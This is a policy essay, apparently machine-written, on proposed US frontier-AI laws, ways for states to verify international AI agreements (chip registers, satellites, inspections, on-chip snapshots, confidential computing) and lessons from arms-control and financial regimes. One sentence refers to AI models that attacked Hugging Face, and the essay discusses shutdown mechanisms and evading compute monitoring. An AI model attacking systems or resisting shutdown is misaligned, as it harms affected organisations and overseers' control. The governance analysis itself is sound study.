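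A judge would make the government present evidence, which it didn't have to do in June. But critics doubt that the government could ever meet the threshold of showing that 50 people are likely to die soon. Suppose testers find that a model can break into hospital networks. They may be unable to show that so many deaths are likely, because that depends on who uses the model and how well the hospitals defend themselves. A judge could allow a two-week suspension on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. That would protect the company from an open-ended ban without requiring proof that the testers can't get yet.

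Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Dario Amodei, in his November essay, supported independent testing with government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

#### Federal and state powers

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the ban would take effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to appear. It also objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a federal power to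 block models with an override of state laws.

Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that by November 26 she had published a summary of each section but no bill text. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE draft, likewise calls that draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

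A federal floor would let California adopt stricter rules. On November 18 Governor Newsom released expert recommendations that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the state adopted them, California could order a developer to shut down a model soon after the federal government approved it. A company could reasonably prefer one strict regulator to two that disagree. But to create a single regulator, Congress would be asking states to give up powers they already have or are close to having, in return for a federal system that might take years to work.

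### An industry regulator

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and it examines its members and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could pay engineers more than the civil service does and change its tests without waiting for Congress. Lau and colleagues write that, according to a Bloomberg report in July, the Trump administration was considering such a body.

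The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If membership were voluntary, Meta could stay out.

FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work and approves its rules, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately. A similar body for AI without such oversight would probably be weaker. If a law made membership compulsory and let officials overrule the body, it might be a quick way to hire testers, but it would be one part of government regulation and could not replace it.

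### Votes after the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An AI bill would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even with every Democrat in favour it would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Those majorities would have to include at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

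Some Republicans support binding rules, including Hawley and the SAFE draft's co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, but Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act by the end of November. AP reports that Congress has not yet agreed on whether federal law should override state law. Leaders also disagree about creating a special committee on AI, and some incoming House chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers.

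Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, or attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Any of the three bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Commerce Department will still have the export controls it used in June.

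## How one state could check another

If Congress passed one of those bills and American officials began testing every frontier model and blocking the dangerous ones, Chinese officials would still have to take Washington's word for it. Researchers have proposed ways for one state to check what another does with AI, and most of them start with chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than data and code because they have owners, occupy physical sites and use a lot of electricity, while data and code can be copied onto a disk.

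*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the computers a state declared do the work it says they did? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same computers do anything else? Does the state have computers it didn't declare?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret training runs in declared data centres but find only 20% of undeclared data centres, the state will build an undeclared one. Its chance of getting caught is then 20%, which is not quite enough to deter it in the earlier example, where the gain was 10 and the penalty was 50.

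### The footprint of a training run

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a useful example. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. That speed is about 40% of the peak that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses for Nvidia's H100. It is below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

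| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per chip per day | 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds | about 3.5 × 10^19 |
| Chip-days for the whole run | 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) | about 2.9 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 2.9 million ÷ 90 | about 32,000 |
| Power | 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts | about 45 megawatts |

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion. The site would use enough power for more than 35,000 American homes, so it would need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. A rival could therefore learn of the project from the chip seller, the electricity company, a satellite or one of the many people working on it.

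Inspectors could use this evidence to decide where to look, but it would not prove that a training run took place. The same 32,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions or model the climate.

### Declaring data centres and chips

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each first gives the other a list of its large data centres, with the owner, location, and number and type of chips for each. Sudland declares 200,000 chips in six data centres.

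The list gives Norland something definite to check, though it proves nothing by itself. If Sudland leaves out a data centre, Norland can prove a breach without working out what the computers inside were doing.

Governments could start collecting lists of chips now, because companies already know what they own. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to clusters with thousands of chips or more, which would exempt most universities and everyone with a gaming computer. They also consider a list of chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, since knowing how many chips a rival has doesn't help anyone copy its model. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

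Sudland would need a law that makes every owner of a large cluster register it, including cloud companies that rent out chips. The law would also have to let the ministry show the register to Norland. None of Sudland's forty existing duties covers this.

### Checking the list from outside

#### Chip sales

Norland first compares the list with chip sellers' records, which show that Sudland's companies have bought 260,000 chips, 60,000 more than the list includes. The missing chips would be enough for nearly two of the 90-day runs at once. But they could also be broken, resold or still in a warehouse, so Norland should ask for an explanation before it accuses anyone.

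This check is practical because so few companies make advanced chips that inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly every new one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced production machines.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could support about 35 such training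 runs at once. But Epoch worked mainly from public sources, and a government with customs files and spies could probably do better.

Export controls already give the US government some of this evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several checks on where exported chips go and what buyers do with them. An official can compare a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business and question, for example, a furniture maker that orders 5,000 AI chips. The paper rates this check and video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It rates audits of the computing power cloud companies provide to each customer as novel, though governments could carry them out under existing arrangements. All of these checks could later serve an international agreement, so using them for export controls would also test them for that purpose.

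The records would help the United States more than China. American officials can use them to see which chips went abroad, but Chinese officials can't use them to learn anything about a data centre in Oregon. To make the check mutual, the United States would have to require companies to disclose their domestic chip sales too, and let China see the totals. Sellers would worry about revealing their customers and prices, but Norland's check requires only the number of chips delivered to each country.

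A chip could also report its own location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares such tracking to the US system for tracing packages of prescription drugs. A government could make tracking a condition of an export licence, but it would need a separate law for chips sold at home. The main chip-making countries would also have to agree on the hardware, and millions of older chips would still lack it.

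#### Electricity and satellites

Norland can also compare the number of chips declared at a site with the site's power use. A data centre with 20,000 chips should draw about 28 megawatts. If it draws 70, it could be running 50,000. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing them with the country's electricity use.

Meter readings are available now, but they are too coarse to show a small violation. They also reveal some commercial secrets, because a competitor could see when a company starts a large training run and roughly how large it is. Sudland would need the legal power to get the readings from electricity companies and pass them on.

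Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment and heat, without Sudland's permission or a new Sudland law. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing another researcher's estimate, write that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100 chips. Their figures imply about 1 kilowatt per chip rather than the 1.4 used in the example. That would reduce the example from 45 megawatts to 32, still well above the 10-megawatt threshold.

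Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to search. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same model to a hundredth, the run would take about 320 chips and 450 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as violations need less computation. They also find that the eight proposals they reviewed cover this task less than the supervision of known data centres.

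Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

### Inspecting a site

An inspector who enters a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the list and look for signs of tampering. This would expose a false count that satellites cannot detect. Inspectors could come on fixed dates, stay permanently, or arrive at short notice when a state suspects a violation.

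Inspections require trained people rather than new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for technical methods that don't work yet. A government willing to admit inspectors could therefore start sooner than one that waits for technology to replace them.

But a visitor may learn how the owner protects the building or who its customers are. Shavit suggests that the owner could instead remove sensitive parts, such as storage drives, from a few randomly chosen servers and send the servers to a neutral site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states not to put AI chips in the same place as advanced military equipment, because military commanders will not want foreigners near that equipment.

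Inspections face a larger legal obstacle than a register does. Norland's law already lets its own officials into any large data centre, but it would also have to let in Sudland's. In the United States, officials generally need a warrant to inspect a business whose owner objects. Congress would have to pass a law stating who may enter, on what grounds a judge may issue a warrant and what foreign inspectors may take home.

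### Working out what the chips did

Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the chips trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. Shavit proposes a way to find out:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The chip keeps a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code that changes if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data.
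2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask for the training record that produced each one.
4. The inspectors and the developer test whether that record would really have produced the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they need cheaper tests, such as repeating a few parts of it.

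Inspectors would need to examine only a small number of chips. Suppose Sudland secretly uses 32,000 of its 200,000 chips for 180 days to train a model with twice the permitted computation. In the last 90 days, every snapshot comes from a model that is already over the limit. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of these chips will take at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 15% chance (0.16 × 0.95) of holding recent evidence. If inspectors check 14 chips over the three months, their chance of finding evidence is 1 − 0.85^14, or about 90%. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to check about 1,500 chips.

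Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. With Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips, his method would need about 470 inspectors to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, but only about 47 to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Shavit's method isn't ready. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and no one has a simple way to tell model training from other heavy computation. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the inspectors' conclusions would apply only to the rest.

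#### Whether to trust the chip

Shavit's method also depends on a chip providing accurate information about its owner's activity. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, because individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware. A government has far more money and unlimited access to its own chips. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

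The alternative is to attach separate devices that both states have examined. Network taps record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure properties such as power use. Analysts then compare the readings with the work that the owner declared. Such devices could be added to existing data centres, and engineers could design them for security instead of speed. But the most revealing taps would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips, and sensors give only approximate answers. Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of them, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

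*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would need far less equipment. The recordings would give inspectors evidence of what the cluster did, but they would still have to interpret it. The method doesn't look for chips that a state has failed to declare.

Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues think that developing and installing separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. They also think work could start quickly with the security features that some leading chips already have, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers to defeat those features. The disagreement partly reflects different standards. A feature that a government could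 defeat with great effort might still be good enough for checking a company, or for an agreement where neither side would gain much by cheating, but it would be a poor basis for limiting training that could decide which country leads.

The estimate of several months also assumes more effort than anyone has yet made. In 2024 one funder granted $4.1 million for research on a leading design for such devices, less than half a percent of the cost of the 32,000 chips in the example.

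These methods would require more from domestic law than any discussed so far. Data-centre owners would have to install the devices or use approved chips, and developers would have to keep detailed training records and let inspectors test them. These records contain a company's most valuable secrets, including its data and training methods.

### Testing a model without taking its weights

Norland may want to know what a Sudland model can do, as well as how much computation went into it. Suppose the two countries agree to ban the release of any model that completes more than 60 of 200 hacking tasks. The developer doesn't want to give Norland the weights, and Norland doesn't want to show the tasks to the developer, because the developer could train the model to fail them.

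Confidential computing is a hardware feature designed for this kind of problem. Both sides first read and approve a testing program. The developer then supplies the encrypted weights, and Norland supplies the encrypted tasks. A protected chip runs the program and releases only the result, with a digital signature showing that it is genuine. A "pass" or "fail" result is one bit of information, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, contain 16 trillion bits, so the result reveals almost nothing about them.

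Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined. That is a good sign, but the participants weren't trying to cheat each other. For rival states, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. Norland's experts would check that the chips run the right tests, while Sudland's guards would check that only the result leaves the building. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets.

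Unlike a fixed set of tests, human inspectors could follow up odd results with new questions, but they would remember what they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because the two states could erase the systems' memories afterwards. Current systems may not be reliable enough.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer is using. They could compare hashes of the two models' weights, but this again requires trusting the developer's computers.

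Sudland would need a law that makes developers submit their models and bans the release of any that fail. Congress or the Commerce Department would also have to make an exception to American export rules, because the controls the United States used against Anthropic in June could stop an American company from putting its weights in a data centre that China helps to guard.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

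Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of breach, including those that leave no physical evidence, because an employee may know about a secret data centre, a skipped test or a false training record. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see part of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Inspectors could also question employees who do not want to report anything, since it is hard for a large group to keep a false story consistent.

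Governments could reward whistleblowers now. Under a US programme for financial whistleblowers, people can receive 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the investment firm Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The firm paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know what a developer is doing.

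Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing and interviews as two separate layers of verification, and say either could in principle cover a whole agreement, though they admit that nobody knows how reliable they would be. Harack and colleagues would use them only to support other methods. That seems safer for an agreement between the United States and China, because an employee who talks to a rival power's inspectors has more to fear than one who reports wrongdoing at a bank.

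This danger is also the main legal problem. California protects employees who report safety concerns, but its law wouldn't necessarily protect someone who described a company's training methods to a Chinese official. Both countries would have to let employees answer an agreed list of questions without being prosecuted for spying or sued for revealing trade secrets. The list would have to be narrow, or the interviews would become a way to steal technology.

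States will also use their intelligence services, whatever they agree to. Spies may find what inspectors are not allowed to see, and they don't need the other state's consent. But a government that accuses a rival using secret evidence often can't show that evidence to anyone else.

### Promises that leave little trace

A frontier training run is relatively easy to find because it needs so many chips at once. After training, a trillion-parameter model fits on an ordinary two-terabyte hard disk, and a small fraction of the chips that trained it can run a copy. Shavit warns that if a developer trains a forbidden model without getting caught, its copies may be impossible to detect.

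A promise about how a model will behave is harder to check than a limit on training. Suppose Sudland promises that its models will refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. Norland can test a model, but the developer may change the model's safeguards the next day, and monitoring electricity use would not reveal the change.

Promises about deployment are somewhat easier to check when they concern mass use. A service with millions of customers may occupy thousands of chips, and anyone can see that it is on sale. But checking a ban on using a model inside the company, for instance to automate research, could require knowing what a few copies are doing in a data centre full of permitted work. Baker and colleagues think secure chips or network taps might eventually make a model's weights usable only on supervised chips, which would let inspectors check small deployments too.

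Military promises are the hardest. The same model on the same computer can sort orders for spare parts or choose targets, and the evidence of which it did is in command systems that no army wants to open. Weapons also carry some of their computing power with them. Harack and colleagues give these rough ratings, assuming that developers will learn to train large models across several small data centres and that states will want to keep sensitive uses secret:

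| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the state that shares it can accept the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

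If these ratings are right, the promise Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is among the hardest to verify. A limit on training runs could become verifiable within a few years, but neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered one.

### The least law that each promise needs

American lawmakers have focused on how their own government can obtain evidence from developers. But a company's report to the Commerce Department doesn't help China check whether the United States is keeping its commitments if the department must keep the report confidential, so even a very light law should state what officials may share.

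More ambitious commitments demand more of governments and companies. An incident alert requires a few companies to tell their own government something they already know. A limit on training requires the government to let foreigners into private buildings and to stop a company from using chips it owns. Some designs would let officials disable chips that lack a valid licence. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

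The table lists the minimum domestic law that would let another state check each promise. Each row assumes the powers in any row above it that relies on the same evidence. The table covers only private companies, because a government can order its own laboratories to cooperate.

| Promise to another state | What the other state could check | Least domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether a notice arrived for an incident that its own victims discovered | Developers must report such incidents to the government within hours, and officials may pass the reports on |
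| Publish developers' safety frameworks and test results | Whether the documents exist, and whether an auditor confirms them | Developers must publish them and admit an auditor, with penalties for false statements |
| Declare large data centres and their chips | The list, against chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | Owners must register large clusters, and officials may obtain sales and meter records and share the totals |
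| Let foreign inspectors confirm the list | The number and serial numbers of chips at each site | Inspectors may enter, with a warrant if the owner objects, under rules on what they may record |
| Test every frontier model before release | Results from a test that both states supervise | Developers must submit models, officials may block untested or failed ones, and export rules allow the joint test |
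| Declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP | Chip records, readings from monitoring devices and employees' accounts | Owners must install monitoring, developers must keep training records, and employees may answer inspectors' questions |
| Train no model above an agreed limit | The same evidence, with a search for undeclared chips | Officials may also search suspected sites, stop a training run, and punish owners who hide chips |

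## How states are brought to join and comply

A government that passed such laws would give up some secrecy and control over its companies, so it would need reasons to join an agreement and to keep to it. Governments have faced the same problem with weapons, pollution, money laundering and cyberattacks, and have tried several combinations of legal force, verification and penalties.

| Agreement | Legally binding? | Who checks? | What does a state risk by breaking the rules or staying out? |
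|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Nobody | Its reputation, and a complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear supplies from abroad, and UN sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | A committee that reviews governments' own figures | Trade in the controlled chemicals |
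| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Inspectors from a specialised agency | Trade in some chemicals, and voting rights |
| Financial Action Task Force standards (1990) | No | Officials from other governments | Foreign investment and easy banking |
| UN norms for cyberspace (2015) | No | Nobody | Whatever other states choose to impose |

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign government had the right to inspect the site. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western governments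 learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and Russia faced no formal penalty.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the proposal in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would expose companies' secrets and defensive research, and would still miss a determined cheat. People raise both objections to inspecting AI developers. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the same data centre can likewise be used for permitted or prohibited work. But a frontier training run, unlike a weapons laboratory, cannot fit into an ordinary building.

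Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. A factory is allowed to cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. American chemical companies would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, so they had a reason to lobby the Senate for ratification, even though it meant letting inspectors into their plants.

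Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a light penalty for using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another's territory, but none ever has. Governments that write strong inspection rights into an AI agreement may therefore find that no one is willing to use them.

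Inspectors can watch a furnace destroy a stockpile of sarin, but deleting an AI model proves little if another copy exists. Most countries had also lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, while the United States and China both want stronger models.

### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. Governments had asked the inspectors mainly to confirm that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha.

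In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare far more, including research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit other places at short notice and take swabs for tiny particles, which can reveal that uranium has been enriched in a room. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force. If the IAEA finds a breach, it can report the state to the Security Council, which has imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

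An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Nuclear inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Checks on frontier AI, by contrast, would achieve little unless they applied to the United States and China, which are also the countries most able to refuse them.

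### The ozone layer

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and report how much they make and trade. No inspectors visit the factories. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and export customers. Richer members also pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

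In 1995 Russia admitted it would miss its deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid it to close its factories, which it did by the end of 2000. A more serious test came in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

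Scientists could catch that violation because all emissions enter a shared atmosphere that anyone can sample. A secret training run leaves no such trace. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, sometimes at a profit, but there is no substitute to sell for a lead in AI. The trade measures worked because members included the main producers, whereas countries without frontier developers would be trying similar measures as customers.

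### Money laundering

The Group of Seven (G7) large economies created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, although the standards are not a treaty. Officials from other governments read a country's laws, visit for a couple of weeks, question its regulators and banks, and publish ratings. They judge what the law requires and whether it works in practice.

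A country with serious weaknesses can be put on a public "grey list" until it carries out an agreed plan. Foreign banks then tend to examine its payments more closely, and investors may go elsewhere. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. So a government can suffer far more for breaking these non-binding standards than the Soviet Union did for breaking a treaty.

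This arrangement suits governments that want few rules, because the reviewers examine regulators and need little access to companies' secrets. In Sudland, the invented country whose ministry files compliance letters without reading them, three visiting officials could ask for the ministry's last ten investigations, find that there had been none, and report this without examining any models.

The task force has been much gentler with powerful members. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put the country on the grey list. Market pressure on the United States and China over AI would probably be weaker still, because a hospital can't avoid both American and Chinese AI as easily as an investor can avoid a small country with weak banking laws.

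### Norms for cyberspace

The UN's norms on cyberspace have neither checks nor agreed penalties. They protect critical infrastructure, and they say that states should not attack computer emergency teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. In December 2015, a few months after experts from countries including Russia had agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but they remained in Russia, where US authorities could not arrest them.

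The experts' next round of talks, in 2016–17, broke down over self-defence and humanitarian law. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. The Indian Express notes that both groups reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. The norms survived, but they didn't protect Ukraine's power grid.

Norms on cyber operations may work better for accidents with AI than for deliberate attacks. A government that orders an attack has a reason to deny it, but one that learns an American company's AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital may be glad to report it. The existing norm against knowingly allowing such operations would apply once the government knew of the break-in.

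### The declaration that Finland and Norway led

Countries without frontier developers can't promise to restrain their own frontier laboratories, so they have tried to influence everyone else's. On September 21, 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint text. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
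2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Italy and Poland were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call.

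The text is an attempt to start a negotiation, and the signatures matter mainly as a sign of who would take part. It doesn't define the thresholds, call for slower development, or commit any signatory to make testing mandatory in its own law.

Britain and France did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of November 9, along with Canada, Japan, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta did not sign.

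Developers promised in Paris to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise covers models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and an auditor could test it by asking a company to shut down a model. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare developers.

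Other parts of the Paris Call are weaker. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but in a country without such standards, a company has nothing to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026).

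### An international body

Supporters of an international AI body disagree about what kind it should be. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, looks to the G7 and the G20 as more focused groups.

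Canada proposes a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the new board would evaluate AI models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). That would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which leaves the examination of individual banks to national authorities. On December 3, Solomon said the need for the new board was more urgent but wouldn't confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

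A body that only made recommendations could start within months because governments wouldn't have to ratify anything, while one that inspected laboratories would need laws in every country where it worked. Members could reasonably begin with common tests and incident reports, then add inspections if they came to trust the body's staff.

The European Union is renewing its efforts to secure a global pact in the hope that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss global rules, though she expects it to take time. But the president would have to negotiate any treaty, and 67 senators would have to approve it. The new Congress could more plausibly help by passing domestic rules that other governments could rely on.

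Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He would rather enforce existing European law and computer crime laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right that enforcement is faster, but governments can do both, and a German court can't order an inspection in California or Hangzhou.

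### Testing as the price of a market

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries put pressure on developers without waiting for a treaty. In a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents.

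Whether a company would accept the demand depends on what it earns in those markets and what compliance would cost. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and keeps 40% of it after the cost of serving its customers. It would lose $100 million a year by leaving Norland if Norland provides 0.5% of its revenue, and $5 billion a year by leaving a coalition that provides 25%.

| Demand | Yearly cost to the company | Norland alone | The coalition |
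|---|---|---|---|
| An outside audit | $5 million | The company accepts | The company accepts |
| Evaluators permanently in its offices | $200 million | The company leaves | The company accepts |
| A six-month delay of every new model worldwide | $10 billion | The company leaves | The company leaves |

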